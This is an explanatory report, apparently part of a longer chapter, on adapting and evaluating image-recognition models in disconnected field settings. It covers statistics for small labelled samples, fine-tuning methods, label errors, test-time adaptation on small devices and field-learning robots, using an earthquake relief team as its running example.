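*Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023) proposes a similar cycle for soldiers. Moore works at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which does research for the US military. Most vision systems at the front, Moore writes, do not measure their uncertainty. Soldiers would use measured uncertainty to decide which images to collect and label, then retrain the model on them. If the model's uncertainty about a particular enemy tank rose, for example, they would gather new pictures of that tank.

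Moore's paper proposes a concept and reports no experiment. It adapts a method from river-flow forecasting that trains two extra models to estimate how far the main model's predictions tend to fall above or below the true values. Calculating those errors requires correct answers, so soldiers would have to label some field images before they could use the method to measure the model's uncertainty.

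## How far can a few dozen labelled examples take a model?

A few dozen labelled examples can show that a model is badly wrong about something, and are sometimes enough to correct it. They are far too few to confirm an improvement of a few percentage points. The relief team needs its 40 labelled photographs both to measure the model's accuracy in the town and to improve it, but a photograph used for training can't also serve as a fair test.

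### What 40 labels can measure

Suppose the team labels 40 photographs chosen at random from the whole town, and the model gets 30 of them right, or 75%. Hoeffding's inequality would put a margin of 21 points on either side of that figure. The Wilson score interval, which applies to simple counts of right and wrong answers, is tighter. For a measured accuracy p̂ on n photographs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

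[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 correct out of 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. That is too wide for most planning, but it excludes the 92% the developers measured, so the team has good evidence that the model is less accurate here.

Many people use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ), but it is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that with 100 examples, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. If the model got all 40 photographs right, the simple formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

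Showing that retraining has helped takes many more labels. Suppose accuracy really rises from p₁ = 75% to p₂ = 80%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests the old and new models on separate samples, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 1,100 photographs.

By the same formula, 40 photographs in each sample would be enough only for a jump like the one from 65% to 90%.

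The team can save labels by scoring both models on the same photographs, because then only the photographs on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If b is the share that only the new model gets right and c is the share that only the old one gets right, the number needed is about

n = 7.85 · [ b + c − (b − c)² ] / (b − c)².

For b = 10% and c = 5%, detecting the same five-point rise takes about 460 photographs. For b = 6% and c = 1%, it takes about 210, which is still five times as many as the team has labelled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever possible, since different models tend to get the same questions wrong.

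### Forty photographs from four streets

These formulas assume that the photographs are independent, and a busy engineer is more likely to photograph ten houses in each of four nearby streets. Houses in one street often share a builder, a material and the same shaking, so the model tends to be right or wrong about them together. If the correlation between its results for two houses in the same street is ρ, and each street contributes m photographs, the sample carries as much information as

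n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

independent photographs. With ρ = 0.3, this is 40 / 3.7, or about 11. The 95% interval around 75% then runs from roughly 45% to 92%.

Photographing more houses in the same four streets would hardly help, because the effective number of independent photographs cannot exceed 4 / 0.3, or about 13. Two houses in each of 20 streets would be equivalent to about 31 independent photographs. Spending an extra hour walking to more streets may therefore help more than spending it on labelling.

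The team does not know ρ in advance. Miller gives a standard error that estimates the effect from the results themselves. If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average, then

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different photographs from the same street. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, this came to about three times the ordinary standard error. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this correction are also unreliable for small samples, and four streets are too few to estimate ρ well. It is safer to spread the photographs out than to correct for clustering later.

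### Dividing the labels

If the team trains on 20 photographs and tests on the other 20, a result of 15 out of 20 gives an interval from about 53% to 89%. With cross-validation, the team could instead train on 32 photographs, test on the remaining eight, and repeat this five times so that every photograph is tested once. This uses the labels more fully, but each round tests a different model, and none of them is the final one trained on all 40.

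Labels can also be used to choose the training settings, such as the number of passes through the examples and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found that accuracy on one satellite-image task ranged from about 20% to more than 60% depending on these settings. The best settings varied even between tasks from the same collection, and cross-validation did not find good settings when examples were scarce.

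One alternative that needs no extra labels is to train a model with each of several settings and average the models' outputs. On satellite images with one labelled example per class, models trained with nine different settings had accuracies from 42% to 71%, with a mean of 60%. Averaging their outputs gave 70%, but required nine training runs instead of one.

Published results often don't count the labels that researchers used for tuning. According to *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), earlier work found that leading adaptation methods beat a retrained last layer only if researchers tuned them for each task on a large labelled validation set. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) tunes on images retrieved from outside sources instead of using local labels. A team working offline would have to collect such images beforehand.

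### Five ways to use the labels

Retraining methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change. The table below is for a hypothetical image model with two classes, 86 million parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), 12 blocks of layers and 768 features.

| Method | Numbers it learns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | Memorises the examples or damages useful features |
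| Last layer only | 1,538 | Cannot use a distinction that the features lack |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | About 149,000 | Can still overfit, or may be too restricted |
| Class prototypes | None, but stores 1,536 | One average cannot represent a varied class |
| Examples in a prompt | None | Takes up input space and has no lasting effect |

**Full fine-tuning** continues the original training on the new examples and lets every parameter change.

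**Training only the last layer** leaves the 768 features unchanged and learns, for each of the two classes, a new weight per feature plus one offset. If the features respond to broken brick but not to cracked adobe, no choice of weights will let the model detect cracked adobe.

**LoRA** leaves each large matrix W in the network unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have 6,144. Adding such a pair to two matrices in each of the 12 blocks, along with a new last layer, gives about 149,000 numbers to learn. The change to each matrix has a rank of at most four, which may be too few independent directions for a large shift.

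**Class prototypes** need no training. The service averages the features of the labelled "damaged" photographs, does the same for the "undamaged" ones, and gives each new photograph the label of the closer average. If some damaged buildings have collapsed roofs and others have cracked walls, their average may not resemble either kind of damage.

**Placing examples in a prompt** works only with models that accept them, such as a language model that can also process pictures. The labelled photographs go before each new question, so if each photograph takes 500 tokens, 40 of them add 20,000 tokens to every request, which is a heavy load for a laptop. The answers may also depend on which examples the prompt includes and their order.

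Luo and colleagues compared several of these methods on ten collections of images, using the same pre-trained model and at most ten examples per class. Retraining only the last layer averaged 77.2% accuracy, full fine-tuning 81.0%, LoRA 81.2% and the best specialised method 82.3%. Retraining the last layer was almost as good as full fine-tuning on photographs of flowers (95.5% against 95.9%) but much worse on plant diseases (75.3% against 83.7%), probably because the model's existing features suit flowers better.

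One paper's own figures do not support its claim that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms methods like LoRA. In a direct comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA averaged 77.7% and full fine-tuning 76.8%. LoRA was significantly better on four of the ten collections and significantly worse on none. It also needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 12, which could determine whether a laptop can run it.

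The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. With full fine-tuning for every model, the average ranged from 68.9% for ResNet-50, an older network, to 85.3% for DINOv2-base, which had been pretrained on 142 million images. The developers make that choice before the team leaves. Captain Jon Haase, who managed underwater robots for the US Navy, described a similar need in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*. He wanted a fleet of models and a registry to track which one to use in each environment. He said that learning from one example or none was not yet a reality.

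### Overfitting, distorted features and forgetting

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold more widely. If most of the damaged houses in the retraining set are blue, the model may treat blue paint as a sign of damage. A model with 86 million adjustable numbers can easily get all 40 training photographs right by learning such patterns.

Full fine-tuning overfitted less than Luo and colleagues expected. It made very small changes throughout the network, and they suggest that staying close to the starting model limited the overfitting. That may be part of the explanation, but LoRA moved much further from the starting model and did at least as well.

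In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford University described a different problem, called feature distortion. A new last layer starts out poorly matched to the network below it, so the early steps of full fine-tuning alter the network's features to compensate. These changes mostly affect inputs like the retraining examples, and the new last layer may then fit other inputs badly. The model can improve on data like the retraining set but do worse on different data than if only its last layer had been trained. Kumar and colleagues proposed training the last layer first and then the whole network.

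Luo and colleagues took their training and test images from the same collections, so their results don't show whether this is still a serious problem. They list tests on shifted data as future work. In the town, the problem could arise if the team labels houses in the old centre and then uses the model in the suburbs.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Luo and colleagues measured something close to it with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names and can therefore attempt classes it was never retrained on. They tested six methods designed for adapting such models, and all six raised accuracy on the retrained classes but lowered it on the others. CoCoOp, for example, raised accuracy on the retrained classes from 69.1% to 81.5% but lowered it on the others from 69.3% to 64.4%. Plain full fine-tuning raised both, to 82.7%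 and 71.3%, so forgetting is not inevitable.

If the relief team retrains its model on adobe, the model might get worse at brick. The team can check for this forgetting by testing the model on a stored set of archive photographs after each update. Mixing some archive photographs into the retraining set helps preserve old skills. With LoRA, the team can recover the original model exactly by removing BA and restoring the old last layer.

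### When a few labels are enough

Suppose a model predicts by multiplying each of 768 features by a weight and adding the results. Forty labels cannot determine 768 weights, since infinitely many combinations of weights would fit them perfectly. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) explains when a small number of field labels can still be enough. If the shift can be arbitrary, they generally are not, even with unlimited archive data and unlimited unlabelled field data. But if the shift affects only a few directions, the model can learn most of what it needs from the other data.

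In a simplified version with three directions u₁, u₂ and u₃, the right weights for the town are

β(town) = β(start) + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃

The archive and the unlabelled photographs determine the starting weights and narrow down the directions, so the labels are needed only to estimate three numbers, c₁, c₂ and c₃. In ordinary linear regression, estimating k numbers from n examples adds an error of about k/n times the variance of the noise. With three numbers and 40 examples, that is about 7.5% of the variance.

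Ha and Chen prove results of this kind for three sorts of shift: a disturbance added to the inputs, a change in a few of the links between features, and a change in how the answer affects the features. In each case, the number of labels needed grows with the number of dimensions the shift affects, not the total number of features. If the team doesn't know which sort it faces, it can retrain from several starting points and use a few more labels to pick the best result. The number of extra labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting points.

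The theory has two limits. The proofs cover linear models that predict a number, so they are only a guide for a neural network that classifies photographs. Unlabelled data help only if the answer causes the input, as when a disease produces symptoms or an earthquake's damage produces rubble. If the input causes the answer, we can't learn how the answers have changed from how common each input is.

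Damage does affect how a building looks, but the team still cannot tell the plaster town from the masonry town using unlabelled photographs, so someone with local knowledge has to suggest what to check. If a builder warns that cracks in a façade may run through the wall, the team only has to find out how often a cracked façade means damage. About 12 of 40 random photographs will show a cracked façade. In the masonry town, about 11 of those 12 buildings will be damaged. In the plaster town, the chance that more than half of them are damaged is less than one in a million, if the photographs are independent. If most of the 12 are damaged, the team could tell the service to label cracked façades "damaged", which would raise its accuracy in the masonry town from 65% to 92%. Twelve labels are enough here because the error is large and the builder knew where to look for it.

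### Results from few-shot experiments

Researchers call learning from a handful of examples few-shot learning, and many of their benchmarks are easier than work in the field. In a typical benchmark, the model trains on hundreds of bird species, then learns new bird species from a few pictures each. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured how much such earlier training helps on eight image collections. Training on the same kind of image raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 points, compared with 23.8 points for training on a different kind. Published scores may therefore be roughly ten points too high for a team whose subject is new to the model.

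Results vary widely around the average. On one task with handwritten characters, scores ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on which other kind of image the model had trained on first. Training first on other characters from the same collection gave 61.7%, so a well-chosen outside source can do better. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also developed a way to rank sources before any training. In half of cases, the source it ranked first scored within 1.4 points of the best one.

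The number of examples per class can also mislead, because the total depends on the number of classes. *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift* (2025) reports accuracy on four kinds of specialised image. The figures below are for TaskRes, an existing method of adapting models like CLIP:

| Examples per class | Satellite images | Plant diseases | Skin conditions | Chest X-rays |
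|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 36.6% | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 39.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 39.4% | 21.4% | 10.3% |
| 16 | 79.9% | 69.4% | 38.1% | 12.9% |

The satellite collection has ten classes, so 40 labels provide four per class, which gave an accuracy of 72.4%. The plant collection has 38 classes, so about the same number of labels provides only one per class, which gave 36.6%. Reaching 69.4% took 608 labels, or 16 per class. On chest X-rays, 16 times as many labels made almost no difference. The paper's own method did better with one example per class, but still reached only 17.1% on X-rays.

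Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, ran an experiment closer to field use. They taught a detector to find and name five new kinds of pill from 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples of each, so the largest retraining set had 50 examples. One version of the detector had first trained on photographs of single pills against plain backgrounds, and the other on cluttered photographs of many pills. On 133 new photographs of overlapping pills, they scored as follows:

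| Examples of each pill | Accuracy (plain start) | Accuracy (cluttered start) | Pills missed (plain start) | Pills missed (cluttered start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 40.6% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 74.0% | 34.2% | 21.0% |

More examples improved accuracy and reduced missed pills for both versions. But for the version with the plain start, classification loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, rose from 0.35 with one example to 0.42 with five, then fell to 0.32 with ten.

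The earlier training data made as much difference as the extra labels. The version first trained on cluttered photographs did better with five examples than the other version did with ten. These figures come without a margin of error, and a different choice of examples might have changed them noticeably.

Chu and colleagues also report accuracies near 99% from a single example of each pill, and conclude that recognition "saturates" almost immediately. But these figures are averages over the last 500 steps of training, so they apparently measure accuracy on the training examples, not on new photographs. They fall slightly as examples are added, from 98.9% to 97.7% for one version and from 99.4% to 98.3% for the other, perhaps because 50 examples are harder to memorise than five. The paper also claims that when pills overlap, recognition stays robust and only locating them suffers, which is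 hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 13.1%.

The retraining also replaced the detector's last layer with one for the five new pills, so the detector could no longer identify any of the old ones. To identify both old and new pills, a pharmacy would need to keep the old layer or retrain on both sets.

### Wrong labels

A large archive can contain some random labelling mistakes without much harm, but in a set of 40 each one matters. If "damaged" has five examples and one is mislabelled, that photograph makes up a fifth of the class prototype.

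Mistakes also distort the measurement. If a model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then for two classes its measured accuracy will be about

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 92% and e = 10%, this comes to 83.6%. The team might conclude that the model's accuracy had fallen by eight points in the town, when the apparent drop came from errors in the labels.

Labelling mistakes that match the model's own are more dangerous, because they raise its measured accuracy. Suppose someone in the masonry town labels from photographs alone and marks every cracked façade "undamaged", just as the model does. In every 1,000 photographs, the model's answers match the labels on all 300 cracked façades and on 635 of the other 700. Its measured accuracy is 93.5%, but its true accuracy is 65%. Retraining on these labels would reinforce the error.

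Having a second person label some of the same photographs will expose careless slips, but not mistaken beliefs that both people share. To find those, someone has to inspect a few of the buildings themselves, preferably including some where the model and the labeller agree.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that each one improves the model as much as possible. One common approach picks the inputs for which the model's predictions are least certain. Another picks inputs that differ from one another, to cover more of the field data.

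The choice of which examples to label can matter a great deal. In tests by Luo and colleagues with one labelled satellite image per class, accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which images they happened to draw. The tests don't show that anyone can identify the best images in advance. Moore proposes that soldiers label the images their model is unsure about, but this doesn't show that those are the best images to label.

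In the masonry town, the model's predictions for the cracked façades are confident, so choosing which inputs to label by uncertainty would miss them. A varied selection would probably include some.

Active learning also interferes with measurement, because labels chosen to improve the model can't simply be reused to test it. In the earlier abstention example, the model was right on 150 of the 200 photographs it was least confident about in each town. If the team labels 40 of those 200, it should expect the model to be right on about 30, or 75%, whether its true accuracy is 92% or 65%.

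A compromise is to sample at random within groups and weight each group's result by its share of the data. The team might label 20 random cracked façades and 20 random photographs of other buildings. In the masonry town, the model would get about 1 of the cracked façades and 18 of the others right. Cracked façades make up 30% of the town's photographs, so estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 1/20 + 0.7 × 18/20 = 64.5%, close to the true 65%. The labels also give the model 20 examples of the kind of building it usually gets wrong.

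### Artificial data and old data

Synthetic data are examples that software generates, such as rendered pictures of damaged adobe houses. The contents of each picture are specified in the software, so every picture comes with a label. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a plan by two companies, Scaleout and AI Verse, to use such data for detecting drones, since real combat footage is often too sensitive or too bulky to move. In Defence Industry Europe's *Duality AI joins U.S. Army's XM30 programme to advance counter-drone AI technology*, a co-founder of Duality AI argues that simulation lets the US Army train and test a model in complex conditions before the hardware is ready. These reasons for trying synthetic data are sensible, but they come from companies that sell it and are not measurements of accuracy.

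The experimental evidence is mixed, and it concerns altered images more than rendered ones. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that earlier training with altered copies of unlabelled images raised accuracy by 27.7 points, compared with 28.0 points for earlier training with labelled images. But *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) found no measurable benefit from training a prototype method on artificially shifted data. With one example per class, accuracy on satellite images was 64.2% without this training and 63.8% with it. The changes on images of birds and skin conditions were smaller, and the margins of error included zero in every case.

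Synthetic data also cannot determine which labels are correct. Whoever writes the software for rendering damaged houses has to decide whether a diagonal crack counts as damage. If they base that decision on the plaster town, the model will learn the wrong rule for the masonry town, even from ten thousand perfect pictures.

Old field data could also supply labels, but they may be out of date. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, examined software that detects network intrusions and malicious programs. It found that the age of the data matters as well as their quality. Where only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how good the model can become. The study was mainly about large organisations that can update their systems regularly,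 so a disconnected team would probably find the problem harder.

Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a dataset by time to estimate how fast it loses value, and so how long a system can run before it needs complete retraining. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses this kind of design for malicious Android apps, comparing detectors tested on the year they were trained on, detectors tested on other years without an update, and detectors retrained on all the data so far.

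Buildings change more slowly than malicious software, but an aftershock can make a whole town's damage labels out of date. If a team labels ten photographs a day and each label stays useful for two weeks, it will never have more than 140 useful labels.

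## How can a model be adapted or updated while it is cut off?

A disconnected team can let software on the device adjust the model using the inputs it receives, or wait for an update prepared elsewhere. Adjustment on the device can correct for smoke or a poor camera within seconds, but those inputs don't come with correct answers to learn from. An outside update can include correct answers, but it may take weeks to arrive, and it is far easier for the device to check who sent the update than whether its contents are right.

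### Adjusting a model without labels

Test-time adaptation means adjusting a model during use from unlabelled inputs. The simplest form recalculates the numbers that keep a network's features on a standard scale. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which transform each feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, normally taken from the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned.

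Suppose smoke hangs over the earthquake town. A feature that responds to sharp edges had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the archive, but has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in the smoke. A broken wall that would have scored 12 in clear air, one standard deviation above average, now scores 7. By the archive's statistics, that is 1.5 standard deviations below average, so the later layers receive a misleading value. If the service re-estimates μ and σ from the town's photographs, the wall is one standard deviation above average again.

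Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a step that also changes γ and β. Their method makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. For each batch of photographs, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate μ and σ for each normalisation layer from the batch, and use them to make the predictions.
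2. Calculate the average entropy of those predictions, and how a small change in each γ and β would alter it.
3. Move each one a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. For γ this is γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Use the new values for the next batch.

Only the scales and shifts are updated, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Lowering entropy can improve accuracy because more confident predictions tend to be right more often, as Wang and colleagues found on corrupted images.

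They tested the method on small photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar damage added by software. At the highest severity, the unadapted model got 40.8% wrong. Re-estimating the statistics cut this to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%, so the simpler step accounted for most of the gain. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found a similar pattern on the same kind of image. Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% under the worst corruption, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% under the mildest.

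These benchmarks add digital damage to familiar photographs, which is close to the best case for re-estimating statistics. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) also tested nine methods on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same thousand kinds of object. One standard network was 63.2% accurate without adaptation and 62.6% with re-estimated statistics. No method exceeded 63.5% under any of the computing budgets tested. The relief team could therefore expect adaptation to help with smoke or a cheap camera, but probably much less with adobe houses. In the masonry town, the photographs match the archive, so re-estimating the statistics would change nothing, and lowering the entropy could only make the model more confident about the cracked façades.

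### How adaptation makes a model worse

Re-estimating statistics assumes that a change in a feature's average comes from the camera or the weather, but it can also come from a different mix of damaged and undamaged buildings. Suppose a feature that responds to rubble is always 10 for damaged buildings and 2 for undamaged ones. If 20% of buildings in the archive are damaged, the feature's mean there is 3.6 and its standard deviation is 3.2. After normalisation, damaged buildings score 2.0 and undamaged ones −0.5, so a cut-off at the midpoint, 0.75, separates them perfectly.

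In a town where 70% of buildings are damaged, the mean is 7.6 and the standard deviation is about 3.7. After re-estimation, damaged buildings score only 0.65, so the same cut-off labels them all undamaged. A real network has many features and would seldom fail this completely, but the error is worrying because the adapted model scores damaged buildings closer to the average as damage becomes more widespread.

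The order of the photographs can cause the same problem even in a town with the usual mix, because a drone that flies along one ruined street delivers a batch of only ruins. *ADVMEM* (2025) tested adaptation on consecutive video frames and found that performance got worse as batches got smaller, since a short run of frames contains less variety.

Small batches also give noisy estimates of μ and σ, and a batch of one gives almost no information about the population. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods designed for continual adaptation fell to about 0.1% accuracy with one image per batch, which is chance level for a thousand classes. The paper's own method, which resets parts of the model when adaptation goes wrong, reached 6.5% with two images per batch and 25.6% with four.

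The entropy objective rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. When most of a model's answers are wrong, making it more confident mostly strengthens its mistakes.

In the extreme case, the model gives every input the same answer with complete confidence, which brings the entropy to zero. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) notes that this collapse happens easily when a stream is unbalanced. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) traces some collapses to individual inputs that cause unusually large changes to the model. It also found that networks whose normalisation does not depend on the batch were more stable.

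Small batches are much less of a problem for newer methods. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports a gain of 1.7 points with one image at a time, almost the same as with batches of 64. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested its method on a stream in which 50 of 1,000 classes dominated throughout. With two images per batch, the method averaged 49.2% error and did not collapse in any of three runs.

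Hwang, Oh and colleagues (*The Batch Size Can Be One*, 2026) calculate a fixed target for each class before any field data arrive, so the targets cannot drift with the stream. Their method also stores one input for each class the model has predicted and regularly classifies these inputs again. If the results show that the model has collapsed, the method resets it. In tests with one image at a time, the method had the highest average accuracy in all sixteen settings. The tests used corrupted benchmark images, so they show that small batches no longer rule out adaptation, but not that adaptation will help in a particular town.

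### What small devices can manage

Re-estimating statistics takes very little computation, but Tent also has to work backwards through the network to calculate how each γ and β affects the entropy. Sreeram and colleagues measured this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using a small image network and corrupted photographs. Making predictions for a batch took about 0.5 seconds, and Tent's extra step took another 1.3 seconds.

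They counted an image as correct only if the service answered it before newer images replaced it in the queue. At full speed, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted model can process them, and at quarter speed they leave four times as long. The last column shows what happened when adaptation had to stop after using 12 seconds of extra computing time:

| Method | Unlimited time | Full-speed stream | Quarter-speed stream | Stopped early |
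|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Tent | 79.7% | 24.0% | 79.7% | 15.0% |

At full speed, Tent classified only 30% of the images and got 79% of those right. Skipping so many images could rule it out for a drone's video feed. A relief team that takes one photograph a minute has enough time to run Tent, but gains only 2.5 points of accuracy over re-estimating the statistics.

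Stopping adaptation early was more harmful. The frozen model was 10.6% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Tent had discarded the original statistics, and the running averages that replaced them had not yet settled. Another method, which kept the original statistics, was still 70.2% accurate after freezing. A service that adapts on battery power should therefore keep a copy of its original settings and restore them if adaptation is interrupted.

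A device can also adapt its model occasionally and keep it fixed in between. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested five methods this way and measured their memory use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a more powerful Jetson board. On very noisy images, the original model was 26.9% accurate. Tent did not improve accuracy with 512 or fewer images, and reached only 46.2% with 8,192. The best method, SHOT, groups images with similar features, gives each group a provisional label and trains on those labels. It reached 37.1% with 128 images and about 74% with 8,192, using 8% more peak memory than the unadapted model. No method worked well with fewer than 64 images.

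In the same experiment, SHOT scored 45.3% on the 128 images it had adapted to, but 37.1% on the full set of 10,000. Researchers usually test these methods on the same images the model adapted to, so a team that did this would have overestimated SHOT's accuracy by eight points.

Danilowski and colleagues also mixed several kinds of damage in one adaptation set, as a week of changing weather might. No method improved the model significantly, and SHOT often made it worse because it grouped images by the kind of damage as well as by their content. The team may avoid part of this problem if it can sort its photographs by camera and weather before adapting, although each group will be smaller.

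Weaker devices may be unable to run these methods. *LeanTTA* (2025) found that adaptation with large batches crashed a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W with two of three networks. When it did run, it took seconds or tens of seconds per frame. Methods that avoid the backward pass are more practical. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) adapts to one image at a time on a Raspberry Pi 5, adding 87 milliseconds to the 652 needed to process the image.

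Quantized models are harder to adapt by small steps, because rounding can erase a small change. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) describes a method that corrects such a model during its normal pass, adding about 7% to the running time on a Jetson board. More computation does not always improve accuracy. *CoDA* (2025) reports that, in tests of 8-bit networks on a Jetson board, re-estimating statistics gave 31.9% accuracy in 5.8 seconds, the paper's own method gave 36.7% in 7.1 seconds, and another method gave 26.8% in 21 seconds.

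### Storing successes in a separate memory

None of these methods has a signal that an answer was right. A robot sometimes does, because its sensors can detect whether it is holding the object it tried to grasp. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, September 2026) describes how robots can use such signals to learn in the field without changing the underlying model.

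The developers first train a base model and freeze it. They then demonstrate each task, and the system stores every skill in it as a "capsule". A capsule contains a code for the situation, the movement, and the three-dimensional reference points that the movement relates to, such as the corners of a box. In the field, the robot retrieves the capsule that best matches the scene and shifts or rotates its movement to fit. If A is the set of stored points and A′ the matching points in the new scene, it chooses the transformation T that minimises

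D(TA, A′) + λ · Ω(T)

where D measures how badly the points line up, Ω is larger for more complicated transformations, and λ sets how much that counts.

The robot stores a new capsule only if the base model's confidence is low, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and sensors confirm that every phase of the action succeeded. If a robot that knows how to carry a shield manages to lift a heavier one, for example, it can start from that success next time. Nobody has to label anything. Unused capsules fade and similar ones merge, which keeps the memory within a fixed size.

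Singh and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle. They report success before and after field learning in three ways:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skills, average of five families | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Missions, average of ten | 70.3% | 80.5% |
| Whole tasks, average of five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |

The paper's headline result is the 13.9-point rise in skill success in the first row, but task success rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on each robot. If a task needed three independent skills, raising each from 74.0% to 87.9% would lift the task's success from about 41% to 68%. The reported tasks started at 65.8%, so the skill and task figures cannot come from the same trials scored in two ways. Singh and colleagues say that the measures are not nested. Because people need finished tasks, the task figure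 is probably the better guide to what a user would notice.

The paper also compares the system with LoRA on backward transfer, the change in success on earlier environments after learning later ones. Averaged over a sequence of five environments, backward transfer was −0.5 points for the capsule system and −11.4 for LoRA. After the fifth environment, LoRA had lost 18.2 points on the earlier ones. The capsule system resists catastrophic forgetting mostly because adding a capsule changes neither the base model nor the existing capsules. However, all five environments were simulated, and nobody retested the physical robots for forgetting.

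The system can extend only the families of skills it already has. It also needs a reliable success signal, and the paper does not report how often the sensors register a failed action as a success. If this happens, the robot stores the mistake and may repeat it. A service that labels photographs of buildings has no comparable signal unless someone inspects the building, which amounts to labelling the photograph by hand.

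Six of the paper's ten authors work for Skylark Labs, which led the work and owns the main training dataset. Singh and colleagues list many things they did not measure, including margins of error and the time a device takes to store a capsule. They also omit the settings used to tune the competing methods. Poor tuning might explain why a rival model had lower task success with LoRA training than without it on all five robots.

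The design comes with formal guarantees that each hold under stated assumptions. Locality means that a capsule affects only situations similar to its own. Bounded authority limits how far stored corrections can move the robot. If capsule i proposes a correction aᵢ with weight wᵢ and confidence qᵢ, the combined correction is

Σ wᵢqᵢaᵢ / max(1, Σ wᵢqᵢ)

The combined correction cannot be larger than the largest single correction. If two capsules each propose moving 3 centimetres to the left, with combined weights of 0.8 and 0.7, the result is (0.8 × 3 + 0.7 × 3) / (0.8 + 0.7) = 3 centimetres to the left. A 3-centimetre correction in the wrong direction would also satisfy this bound. There is also a convergence guarantee. These guarantees do not concern accuracy, and the paper states that they "do not guarantee task success".

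### The update loop

New labels usually have to come from people, many of whom are somewhere else. In the earthquake town, the team might collect 1,000 photographs and send them out. Engineers label them, the developers retrain the model and test it on photographs kept out of training, and someone authorised to release the new model signs it. It then goes back to the town, where the team installs it.

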